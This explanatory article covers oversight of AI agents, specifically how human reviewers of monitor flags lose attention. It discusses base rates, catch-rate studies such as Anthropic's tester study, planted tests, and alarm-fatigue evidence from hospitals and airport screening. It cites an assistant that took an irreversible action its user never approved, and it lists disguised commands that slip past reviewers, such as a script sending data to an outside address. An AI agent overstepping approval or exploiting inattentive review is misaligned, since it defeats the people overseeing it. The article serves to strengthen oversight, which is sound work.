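# Keeping human reviewers attentive when automated monitors flag most AI agent actions

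## What a monitor's flags ask of the person who reviews them

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that takes actions to complete a task, such as running commands on a computer, editing files, sending messages or calling outside services. Some of these actions can cause irreversible damage, so organisations that use agents often run a monitor, a second piece of software that examines the agent's actions and flags those that may be dangerous. A person, the reviewer, looks at each flag and decides what to do about it. This protects people only while the reviewer is paying attention, but a monitor on a busy system can raise hundreds or thousands of flags a day, nearly all of them for harmless actions. The practical problem is keeping the reviewer able to notice the rare flag that matters.

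### Actions, monitors and two kinds of review

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a loop. The model plans a step, the software around it carries out the step with a tool, and the model uses the result to plan the next step. A request to fix a failing test can lead to dozens of actions that the person who made the request didn't individually choose, such as reading files, installing a package, changing a line and running the test again.

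That freedom makes agents useful, but it also produces surprises. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, drew attention to an ABC News report about an assistant that made changes in a gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. Both steps served the user's request, but the user had not explicitly approved either.

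A monitor can draw on more than an agent's actions. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber security agencies from five countries recommend monitoring user prompts, tool calls, and the agent's memory, internal reasoning, decisions and actions. Monitors use this material in different ways. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) built a monitor for coding agents that uses fixed rules for clear cases and a language model for the rest, and gives every action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that score below a chosen threshold run, and the others are flagged. Lowering the threshold flags more of the dangerous actions but also more of the harmless ones.

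Human review then takes one of two forms. In the first, called an approval gate, the agent pauses at a flagged action and waits for a person to approve or reject it. Turan points out that agent frameworks have this pause built in, but that the choice of which actions to pause on usually rests on intuition. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives the example of CodeBuddy, a coding agent that the Chinese company Tencent makes and its engineers use. By default, CodeBuddy can read files and list directories freely, but it needs a person's approval to modify a file, run a shell command or make a network request.

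In the second form, the agent carries on and a reviewer later works through the records that the monitor flagged. This reviewer has time to compare records and look things up, but the action has already happened, so they can at most reverse it, limit the damage or prevent a repeat. At a gate, the reviewer can prevent the damage, but work stops until they answer, and they are often the person who wants the work finished. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) centers on this double role, in which the user of an agent is trying to get a task done and is also supposed to oversee the agent.

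Judging a single flag can require knowledge of the project, as two commands from Turan's test set show. `rm -rf node_modules` deletes a folder without asking for confirmation. It looks alarming but is routine, because the folder holds downloaded packages that the next installation restores. `git reset --hard` discards recent changes to a project, which are lost if they exist nowhere else. A reviewer can't tell from the commands alone whether the deleted work can be recovered. Mitchell and colleagues add that an overseer has to keep track of the agent's goal, current state and earlier actions while making each decision. IMDA recommends short requests that state the risk instead of long logs, and CodeBuddy attaches a plain-language explanation to complicated commands. Such explanations help, but IMDA also warns that a model's written reasoning may not accurately explain why the agent acted.

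### How rare dangers swamp a good monitor

Five quantities describe a review process.

- The *base rate* is the share of all actions that are in fact dangerous.
- *Sensitivity* is the share of dangerous actions that the monitor flags. Turan reports its complement, the missed-danger rate.
- The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless actions that the monitor flags.
- *Precision* is the share of flags that point at something dangerous.
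- The *catch rate* is the share of dangerous actions shown to a reviewer that the reviewer stops.

All five depend on someone having decided what counts as dangerous. Turan argues that there is no single correct answer, because it depends on context and on how much risk an organisation tolerates. A team that counts every unreviewed software installation as dangerous will have a far higher base rate than a team that counts only destroyed data and leaked secrets, even if their agents behave identically. The two teams' figures therefore can't be usefully compared.

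The false-positive rate is the easiest of these to misread. It is the share of harmless actions that the monitor flags. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of how security teams sort their alerts, uses the same definition. When the false-positive rate is 5%, nearly all of the flags may be wrong, not just 5% of them.

Precision follows from the other rates by Bayes' theorem. Write $b$ for the base rate, $s$ for sensitivity and $f$ for the false-positive rate. Of all actions, a share $b \times s$ is dangerous and flagged, and a share $(1-b) \times f$ is harmless and flagged. So

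$$\text{precision} = \frac{b \times s}{b \times s + (1-b) \times f}$$

Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, of which 2 are dangerous, and the monitor flags 90% of the dangerous ones, or 1.8 a day on average. The number of safe actions it also flags depends on its false-positive rate. The table shows the results for a rate of 5% and for a rate of 60%, which represents a monitor that flags most of what the agents do. The last row assumes that a reviewer spends thirty seconds on each flag.

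| | False-positive rate 5% | False-positive rate 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions flagged per day | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Harmless actions flagged per day | about 500 | about 6,000 |
| Precision | about 0.36% | about 0.03% |
| Flags for each dangerous action among them | about 280 | about 3,300 |
| Reading time per day | a little over 4 hours | 50 hours |

At 5%, one person could in principle read every flag, and about one in 280 would be dangerous. At 60%, reading them would take more than six people a full working day. In both columns, a reviewer's record of decisions shows little about how carefully they read. At 5%, someone who approves all 500 or so flags unread is right about all but one or two of them, so a high approval rate, which is common among users of coding agents, isn't enough to show whether someone reviewed the flags carefully or not at all.

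Better sensitivity would hardly help, since a monitor that flagged both dangerous actions would only raise precision at the 5% setting from 0.36% to 0.40%. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.018%, or roughly two false flags a day. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made the same calculation for intrusion-detection software. He assumed a million log records a day and two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. Even with perfect detection, the false-positive rate had to be as low as 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of the alarms to be real. His inputs, like those used here, were assumptions, but the conclusion does not depend on their exact values. When harmless events outnumber dangerous ones by thousands to one, precision depends mainly on the false-positive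 rate.

How flags should be counted also depends on what each flag does. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), a paper on detecting the moment when an agent is about to leak information, separates two cases. The flag rate per action gives the workload if each flag sends one action to a reviewer, but if a flag halts the whole agent, the relevant figure is the number of runs with at least one flag. An agent that takes 20 harmless actions in a run, each with an independent 5% chance of a flag, would halt in 64% of its runs. In practice, flags tend to cluster in the same runs, which lowers that figure, but a low rate per action can still interrupt a large part of the work.

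### An old problem in hospitals and software

People who hear many alarms that need no action start to respond more slowly or stop responding, which is called alarm fatigue. It may set in because, at the precision figures above, a reviewer who assumes that an alarm is probably nothing is usually right. Axelsson believed, but had not measured, that low precision would quickly teach security staff to ignore all alarms, even when there were few enough to investigate in full. Hospitals met this problem early because their situation is similar. Bedside monitors sound when a reading such as heart rate or blood oxygen crosses a limit, and staff have reason to set the limits cautiously because a missed emergency can kill a patient. The monitors also keep electronic records, so hospital researchers can count alarms per bed per day and compare them with what the patients needed.

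Software companies have met this problem with static analysers, which are programs that look for faults in code without running it. An analyser might report that a variable could be empty when the code uses it, or that text typed by a user could reach a database unchecked. It has to account for everything the code might do, and no analyser can do this correctly for every possible program, so designers have to accept missed faults, false reports or some of each. Developers stop reading the reports if they get too many that they consider useless. Large companies such as Google and Facebook have run analysers for years and can compare each finding with what the developer did next, so they have a long record of which findings people act on.

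The first run of an analyser on an old program can produce thousands of findings at once, and few teams will stop work to go through them all. A common way out is a baseline: a stored record of the known findings, which the tool uses to hide them from then on, so that developers see only what is new. To recognise an old finding the tool compares a fingerprint, a value computed from the finding, with the fingerprints in the record. The same device is available to anyone who reviews agents' flags. It cuts the reading sharply, at the risk that some of the hidden findings are real dangers that nobody has ever resolved. (In security guidance for agents, including that of the Australian Signals Directorate, "baseline" more often means a description of an agent's normal behaviour or an approved specification. Here it always means the stored record of findings.)

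### Three factors between a dangerous action and a reviewer who stops it

A dangerous action has to pass through three stages before anyone stops it. The monitor must flag it, the flag must reach a reviewer, and the reviewer must recognise the danger and act. The chance of success is the product:

$$P(\text{stopped}) = \text{sensitivity} \times \text{share of flags shown} \times \text{catch rate}$$

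The middle factor is the share of flags that remain visible after the baseline has hidden some. For the multiplication to be exact, this share must count only flags on dangerous actions. A baseline can hide nine tenths of all flags without harm if they were all on harmless actions, but it is a serious failure if they included the one flag on a dangerous action. The total number of hidden flags doesn't show which of these happened. If review happens after the action, "stopped" has to mean that the reviewer found the action and responded effectively.

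Suppose that sensitivity is 90%, that 95% of dangerous flags are shown, and that the catch rate is 60%. The product is 51%, so about one of the two dangerous actions a day in the example gets through. Now suppose that someone lowers the monitor's threshold until sensitivity reaches 99%, which multiplies the number of flags, and the catch rate drops to 30%. The product falls to 28%. The process as a whole now catches fewer dangerous actions, even though the monitor's sensitivity, the measure its makers would probably judge it by, has improved.

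Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, treated an automated alarm and the person who answers it as one detection system, in settings such as cockpits and power-station control rooms. Designers usually chose the threshold that gave the best balance of detections and false alarms for the alarm alone. In their mathematical analysis, Sorkin and Woods found that this threshold was not the best one for the alarm and the person together, and they concluded that designers should consider the operator's workload when setting it.

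Sensitivity is mostly a property of the monitor and its threshold. The other two factors depend on how an organisation designs its review process. The organisation decides what the baseline hides and for how long. It also decides how many flags each person reviews and how much each flag explains, and the catch rate varies with both. To simulate the effect of load, Turan assumes that a reviewer is perfectly reliable up to some capacity, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further flag, down to a floor of 20%. No one fitted this formula to real people. Under it, a reviewer with a capacity of 50 flags a day at the 5% setting above would reach the floor by the ninetieth flag, with more than 400 still to come.

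Measuring whether real reviewers decline that steeply requires more than ordinary review logs, which record the actions a reviewer approved but not which of those approvals were mistakes.

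## Measure how many dangerous actions reviewers catch

Searching old approvals for mistakes is a slow way to find the catch rate. In the worked example, at a false-positive rate of 5%, about 1.8 of the day's roughly 500 flags are for dangerous actions. To collect 140 real cases, someone would have to re-examine about 39,000 flags from 78 days of work, and judge them better than the first reviewer did. A planted test is quicker. Someone shows the reviewer a harmless imitation of a dangerous action and records whether the reviewer stops it. In August 2026, the AI company Anthropic published the results of such a test, in which more than a thousand people stopped about one dangerous command in seven.

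### What 1,053 paid testers let through

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user to approve each command through a permission prompt. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers, supplied by a research vendor, who worked in a purpose-built environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

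The testers caught the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6% (95% confidence interval about 11.6% to 15.8%). The catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer that Anthropic was promoting blocked 89% of the same commands.

There are stronger reasons for doubt than sample size. Anthropic published the study to explain why it was replacing these prompts with its automated reviewer, so a low human score helped its case. An outside vendor recorded the answers, which makes miscounting less likely, but someone still had to choose the commands and the task, and those choices affect how alert people are. The testers also weren't working in their own codebases. A developer whose own work or customers' data is at stake may read more closely than someone paid to get through a session. However, the testers knew they were being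 evaluated, which should have made them more careful than usual. Their expertise is also unclear, because Anthropic calls them professional testers in its text but paid developers in the chart caption that the programmer Simon Willison reproduces.

The fall from 17% to 5% may reflect which testers reached the later prompts rather than a decline in attention, because each tester saw only one dangerous prompt and the early and late figures come from different people. Suppose 30% of testers are careful and catch 45% of dangerous commands at any point in a session, while the other 70% hurry and catch 5%. Early on, the whole group would catch 17%. If the careful testers worked too slowly to reach a fiftieth prompt, only the hurried testers would remain, and the late group would catch 5% even though nobody's attention had declined. The late figure is also less certain than the overall one because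 it comes from fewer people. If 100 testers had reached that point and 5 had caught the command, the 95% interval would run from about 2% to 11%.

### Why an approval rate does not measure attention

Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts in ordinary use. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier figure of 93%. Anthropic thinks a rate this high suggests that many users approve by reflex, though it accepts that most prompts are probably for safe commands. If most are safe, the approval rate alone can't show whether users approve by reflex, since even a perfect reviewer in the worked example would approve 99.6% of flags. If dangerous actions are anywhere near that rare in ordinary use, users must be rejecting most of the 3% for some reason other than real danger.

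In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents about why they intervene while an agent is working. The most common reason, given by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Respondents also named a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) and changes beyond what they had requested (51%). Only 34% named a risky or destructive command.

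These reasons probably explain much of the difference between single actions and plans. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that they scrutinise plans more closely. That may be true, but a plan is also a natural place to clear up a misunderstanding or ask for something simpler. Users may reject a safe plan because it isn't what they wanted, and doing so means little more than waiting for the next version. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach. Tools could also let users mark a rejection as "dangerous" or "not what I wanted", which would make the rejection rate a much more useful measure of safety.

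In the tester study, people who had seen 50 or more prompts rejected about 5% of dangerous commands, only slightly more than the 3% of ordinary prompts that Claude Code's users reject for any reason. The testers may have barely distinguished dangerous commands from the rest. This comparison is loose because the two groups are different people doing different work. It would be better to compare the testers' own rejection rates for dangerous and harmless prompts.

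Even attentive reviewers can approve dangerous actions if the prompt doesn't tell them enough. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) counts uninformative approval prompts as a factor in 31 of the 290 reports it examined. One of its examples is `python3 setup.py`, a command that looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. Reading that prompt more closely would not reveal the danger. A measurement therefore has to separate mistakes caused by inattention from those caused by missing information, because the remedies are different.

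Asking reviewers how carefully they read takes little effort, but the answers are hard to use. Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approve by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. Careful habits elsewhere and knowledge of the risk don't reliably predict how someone handles approvals. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 64% of respondents often approved at least one type of action without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Developers who knew of a security or privacy incident, or of a worrying practice, involving agents approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't (70% against 43%), and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much each person used agents.

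### People catch more when threats are common

Players of a 2026 browser game caught threats at nearly five times the rate of Anthropic's testers. They approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, from scalex.dev, analyses about 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 plays and reports that the average player missed about a third of the threats. But about 34% of the commands were threats, and the game's author warns that threats are much rarer in daily work. Players also knew they were looking for threats, and an average play lasted only about ten commands. Even in so short a game, players improved over the first few commands and then missed more threats towards the end, though the author suspects this was partly because time was running out.

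*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found something similar with people who don't work in software. In one arm of the experiment, 34 participants approved or denied each of the 18 actions that a simulated assistant took over a day. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages, and participants blocked 59.6% of these. That figure isn't a catch rate for serious threats, because some of the seven were hardly dangerous, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% of participants allowed. As in the game, bad actions made up more than a third of what people saw.

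Neither study varied how common the bad actions were, so neither can show that rarity explains why Anthropic's testers did poorly. The evidence on rarity comes from psychology. In 2005 Wolfe and colleagues had people search for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half of the searches contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have since found it with letters, driving hazards and medical images.

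*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It measured how well people could tell targets from non-targets separately from how much evidence they wanted before reporting a target. Rarity had no reliable effect on people's ability to tell the two apart, but it made them want much more evidence, by about 1.8 standard deviations. The analysis found no reliable difference between professionals and novices. Small studies tended to report bigger effects than large ones, which often means weak results went unpublished, so the true effect may be smaller. If rarity makes reviewers reluctant to report a danger but leaves them able to recognise one, changing the conditions of review could bring the catch rate back up.

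The clearest test on people doing their real jobs comes from breast cancer screening. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal workload over nine months. The 14 radiologists there missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half of the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. All six found 7 of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic. Besides cancer being more common in the laboratory, everyone there knew it was a study. However, people would presumably try harder with patients who seemed real.

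Reviewers may be more likely to miss rare kinds of dangerous actions, even when dangerous actions in general are common. In the phone game Airport Scanner, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Dangerous actions are similarly rare at the worked example's better setting, where they account for about 0.36% of flags. Most of the experiments that Caruso and colleagues combined used higher rates, of 2% to 5%.

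The effect doesn't always appear. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no rise in misses when targets were rare, perhaps because the task was easy. All of these tasks involve looking for something in a picture. Reading a command and working out what it will do is a different skill, so the numbers don't carry over directly to people who review agents. Those reviewers probably also miss more when dangerous actions are rare, because someone who has approved hundreds of harmless actions has reason to expect the next one to be harmless.

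### How airports plant tests

Airports have the same problem, since real bombs and guns almost never turn up in passengers' bags. Many use threat image projection, which *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the image of a real bag. The system gives feedback on the screener's answer and tracks the screener's hit rate, the share of inserted threats they found. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports must retrain and pass a test before returning to work if their hit rate falls below a minimum.

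Screeners typically find about 80% to 90% of the false threats, but the test images can be recognizable as fakes. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 test images from one airport, and 34% of the images showed either a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The rate was 65% for loose items in a tray and 8% for bags. A screener who learns to spot obvious fakes will score well without getting better at finding real weapons.

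In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested whether planted targets make people better at finding real ones. Students searched for a letter T among Ls, and one display in ten contained a T. When the researchers added displays that always contained a T, and told the students afterwards where it was, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays without raising more false alarms. In a second experiment, students also searched for the letter O. Those whose added displays contained only one of the two letters got no better at finding the other. Planted tests may therefore help reviewers catch only dangers that resemble the tests.

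Other results are less favourable. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier attempt to reduce misses of rare targets using seven methods. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve detection over having two people screen the images. It is safest to use planted tests to measure the catch rate, without relying on them to improve it.

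### Planting tests among an agent's flags

The measured catch rate depends largely on which dangerous actions are used as tests. Players of the browser game missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, such as `rm -rf /`, which tries to delete everything on the computer. They missed 35.0% of commands that reached outside the task, for example to read stored passwords. They most often missed `npm run analyze`, which 64.7% of players approved. This command runs whatever script the project has stored under that name, and in the game the script sent data to an outside address. The log above the prompt showed this, but most players evidently didn't read it or didn't see what it meant. A team that tests only obvious deletions will overestimate how many dangerous actions its reviewers catch. It should test several kinds of danger, including its own past incidents, and report the result for each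 kind.

*Stop Pressing 1*, Sabri's poster at the DEF CON 34 security conference, lists disguised faults that would suit harder tests, including a hidden change to a command's settings, a side effect that the agent's summary leaves out, and a software package swapped for a different one. Each test has to contain enough information for a careful reviewer to find the danger, because otherwise a miss would reflect what the prompt left out rather than how well the person reviewed it.

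A test at an approval gate must also be safe to approve. Anthropic's method of changing only the displayed text is risky in production, because a reviewer who approves the false text also approves a real action that they never saw. It's safer to insert an extra prompt that isn't connected to any action, and then show the real one. If the review happens after the action, the planted record needs a hidden label so that nobody starts a real investigation. Evans and colleagues revealed that a case was a test only when a radiologist tried to file a final abnormal report on it. Test results should also stay out of any stored permissions or baselines, where they could affect real flags later.

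Tests that come too often make danger seem common, which defeats their purpose. Evans and colleagues planted so few cases that the share with cancer rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%, which they thought too small a change to affect the result. No radiologist reported recognising a planted case. At a rate of 1%, the 500 daily flags in the worked example would include about five tests. Tests should come at random times, and reviewers should know that they will be tested but not when. To find out whether attention falls during a shift, a team should test the same people both early and late in the shift, which avoids the problem with the session-length figures in Anthropic's study.

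Feedback can help or harm reviewers' detection of dangerous actions, depending on when they get it. Caruso and colleagues found that the low-prevalence effect was larger in experiments that told people after every search whether they had been right. They attributed this to the fact that when targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that nothing was there. So a review tool shouldn't tell people they were right after each routine approval. Feedback after planted tests is different, because it reminds reviewers that dangers do occur. Becker and colleagues concluded that the extra targets helped by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone did not explain the benefit. But making danger seem more common also changes the catch rate the team is trying to measure. One solution is to run a first round of tests without feedback to learn the ordinary catch rate, then add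 feedback and see whether the rate rises.

Along with the catch rate, teams need to measure the share of safe actions that reviewers wrongly block. Someone who rejects 15% of all prompts at random will catch about 15% of the dangerous ones, slightly more than Anthropic's testers did. In the browser game, 35.2% of players caught every threat, but only 20.8% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. Players blocked `rm -rf dist/` 45% of the time, although it only deletes files that the next build will recreate. The test set should therefore include harmless commands that look alarming, just as Evans and colleagues included 50 healthy cases. Yan reports the two kinds of error separately. Participants who had to approve or deny each action blocked 59.6% of the assistant's overreach, but also about 6% of the actions that the task required. At 500 flags a day, a reviewer who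 blocked 6% of harmless actions would stop about 30 legitimate actions.

### How many tests are enough

The number of tests depends on the difference that a team wants to detect. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the catch rates under two conditions, for example early and late in a shift. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of tests in each condition is roughly

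$$n \approx (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

With catch rates of 15% and 5%, close to the early and late figures in Anthropic's study, this gives 137. The table uses a slightly more exact formula, which gives about 140.

| Catch rates to tell apart | Tests needed in each condition |
|---|---|
| 60% and 30% | about 42 |
| 15% and 5% | about 140 |
| 60% and 50% | about 390 |
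| 15% and 10% | about 690 |

A team can detect a large drop in attention quickly, but it needs hundreds of tests to confirm a small one. At five tests a day, two conditions of 140 tests each would take 56 working days. At the same 1% rate, a reviewer who sees only 50 flags a day would get one test every two days and need more than two years to finish. Most teams will therefore have to pool results from several reviewers, as Evans and colleagues did because each radiologist read only about eight of the planted cases. A pooled figure can hide one very inattentive reviewer among several careful ones. The formula also assumes that tests are independent, so a team whose results vary a lot between reviewers needs more tests than the table shows.

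A team that wants to show its reviewers miss very little needs a different calculation. If the true miss rate is $m$, the chance of passing $n$ tests without a miss is $(1-m)^n$. For 60 tests, this chance falls to 5% when $m$ is about 4.9%. So if reviewers pass 60 tests without a miss, the team can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 5%. A single miss raises that limit to just under 8%. These limits apply only to dangers like the ones in the tests, so 60 tests with obvious deletions would provide almost no evidence of how often reviewers miss a disguised script.

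### What decision time can and cannot show

Planted tests arrive slowly, so between them it helps to track how long a reviewer takes over each decision, which most review tools could easily record. This time will probably fall as attention does. When threats are rare, baggage screeners declare a bag clear sooner and look at fewer of the objects in it, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. Very short times are the most informative, because a reviewer who decides on a long command in half a second can't have read it.

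Wu and colleagues used a version of this idea to filter their own survey responses. Completion times from one recruitment channel fell into two overlapping groups, one fast and one slow. The researchers fitted a curve to each group and discarded responses that took less than 13 minutes, the point at which a response was about equally likely to belong to either. A team could look for the same two groups in its reviewers' decision times and watch whether the fast group grows. It should compare times for similar actions, since a familiar file edit takes less reading than a long shell command. A very long time may only mean that the reviewer took a break.

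But decision time doesn't capture much of what affects detection. In Becker and colleagues' third experiment, planted targets raised detection from 68.0% to 75.6%, but with or without them, people took about seven seconds to decide that a display was clear. Eye tracking showed that people looked at about as many items as before but had become better at choosing where to look first. A reviewer can also look at a prompt for the usual ten seconds while thinking about something else. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, a study of 60 people, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering.

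Another easily collected signal is whether the reviewer opened the details before answering. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected line-by-line changes to code were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets without close review. Both behaviors were self-reported. Also, once reviewers learn that the tool counts clicks on "show details", some will click without reading. A team can use such signals to decide when to plant extra tests, for example when a reviewer's typical decision time halves within a week.

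## Limit how many flags one person receives

If reviewers catch less as flags accumulate, sending each of them fewer should help. Most of the evidence comes from hospitals, where nurses have dealt for decades with alarms that rarely need action, and it only partly supports this idea. Nurses take longer to reach patients whose monitors have recently sounded many needless alarms, but when one hospital cut its alarms by about 70%, its staff did not respond any faster. A limit on flags is still worth setting, but a team should base it on its own reviewers' results and shouldn't expect it to restore attention by itself.

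### How many alarms a hospital produces

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in five adult intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, during March 2013. The monitors of 461 patients produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per occupied bed per day. At that rate, a nurse looking after two patients would hear one of their alarms about every four minutes.

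Four nurse scientists compared 12,671 of the alarms for abnormal heart rhythms with the patients' other readings and judged 88.8% of them false. Precision was therefore about 11%, roughly thirty times the 0.36% in the worked example. Even true alarms often needed no action. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm that can kill, 93% were for episodes too short to warrant treatment. GE Healthcare, which made the monitors, paid for the study but had no role in collecting or analysing the data.

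Drew and colleagues counted and classified alarms but did not measure whether or how quickly nurses responded. They mention a patient who died in 2010 after several low-heart-rate alarms that no one working on the unit recalled hearing. Federal investigators named alarm fatigue as a contributing cause. One death can't show how response changes with the number of alarms, and few researchers had studied this relationship.

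### Slower responses after many needless alarms

*Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* (Paine, Goel and colleagues, 2016) found 32 eligible studies of hospital monitor alarms published between 1980 and April 2015. Only two of them related the number of alarms to how quickly nurses responded.

In one study, Voepel-Lewis and colleagues timed responses to low-oxygen alarms on an adult ward. Nurses took an average of 57.6 seconds to respond to the quarter of patients with the most alarms, and 45.4 seconds for the quarter with the fewest. But the researchers found no link between response time and the number of *false* alarms. This fits poorly with the usual account of alarm fatigue, in which false alarms teach people to stop responding. Nurses may have been slower to respond to patients with many alarms because those patients were sicker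 and kept them busier.

Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, ran the other study at a children's hospital. They put up to six cameras in a patient's room, filmed 40 sessions with 36 nurses, and had trained reviewers decide whether each alarm had needed action. The reviewers judged that 12.9% of alarms in intensive care and 1.0% on the general ward had. For alarms that sounded while no clinician was in the room, the researchers timed how long the nurse took to enter or look in. They then grouped these alarms by how many needless alarms the same patient had produced in the previous two hours.

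| Needless alarms in previous two hours | Intensive care, modelled response (minutes) | Ward, modelled response (minutes) | Ward, half of alarms answered within (minutes) | Ward, three quarters answered within (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 | 7.7 | 9.8 | 17.8 |
| 30–79 | 5.3 | 11.5 | 11.6 | 22.4 |
| 80 or more | 8.5 | 15.6 | 8.3 | 57.6 |

The modelled times rise steadily, but the last two columns show that the slowing on the ward was concentrated in the slowest quarter of responses. These began at just under 18 minutes in the quietest group and at nearly an hour in the group with 80 or more needless alarms. The median response was slightly faster in the 80-or-more group than in the quietest. An average or a median could therefore hide most of the danger, so a team that tracks its reviewers should look at the worst cases too.

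These results come from very little data. The heaviest group contained 58 alarms on the ward and 27 in intensive care, possibly from only a few patients, and its response times did not differ reliably from those of the middle group. The sample was too small to adjust for how sick each patient was or how busy the nurse was. The researchers also counted the alarms from each patient, not all the alarms each nurse heard. A nurse who knows that a child keeps kicking off a sensor has good reason to finish another task first, and on video that delay would look the same as one caused by a nurse who had stopped listening.

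A larger study at the same hospital suggests that nurses often know which alarms matter. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* summarises 551 hours of video of 100 patients and 38 nurses. Nurses took several minutes on average to respond to an alarm, but under one minute when it needed action. They responded fastest to alarms for lethal heart rhythms. According to HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*, only 50 of the 11,745 alarms needed action, so the under-one-minute average is not very precise. Still, it suggests that much of the delay in these studies was in responding to alarms that could safely wait.

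The hospital also found that nurses responded a little more slowly with each hour of a shift. This could be because of the alarms they had already heard or the hours they had worked, and the two causes call for different remedies. Nurses with less than a year of experience responded faster than others, which may mean that nurses come to ignore alarms over the years, or just that new staff are more cautious. In interviews for *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* (2026), more experienced nurses seemed better at managing alarms, but that doesn't show that they respond to them faster.

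In *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) analysed a much larger sample of 396,011 alarms from three Swedish hospitals. The busier hospitals averaged one alarm every 30 seconds. Staff typically confirmed high-severity alarms in 11 seconds and low-severity alarms in 132 seconds. High-severity alarms took one second longer to confirm when there were 128 more alarms an hour, while low-severity alarms took one second longer when there were only 4.8 more. If these relationships are linear, doubling the number of alarms at the busier hospitals would add about one second to the confirmation time for high-severity alarms and 25 seconds for low-severity alarms.

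The Swedish staff seem to have prioritized the serious alarms and let the others wait. Reviewers of agents may do the same, which would be reasonable if a monitor's scores were reliable. But a disguised command can get a low score, and a reviewer at an approval gate can't put off a flag the way a nurse can put off an alarm, because the agent stays paused until the reviewer answers. The quickest way to deal with a flag that looks unimportant is therefore to approve it.

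### Fewer alarms have not reliably brought faster responses

Removing needless alarms may not make staff respond faster. Harlem Hospital Center in New York audited the alarms in its 20-bed adult intensive care unit and changed the default settings on heart monitors, infusion pumps and ventilators. It also trained staff on the new settings and on the need to answer the remaining alarms very quickly. Alarms fell from 4.5 per patient per hour to about 2 after one month and about 1.3 after four, according to MDedge's *Alarm reductions don't improve ICU response times* (2017). But the share of alarms answered within 60 seconds fell from 60% at one month to 12% at four.

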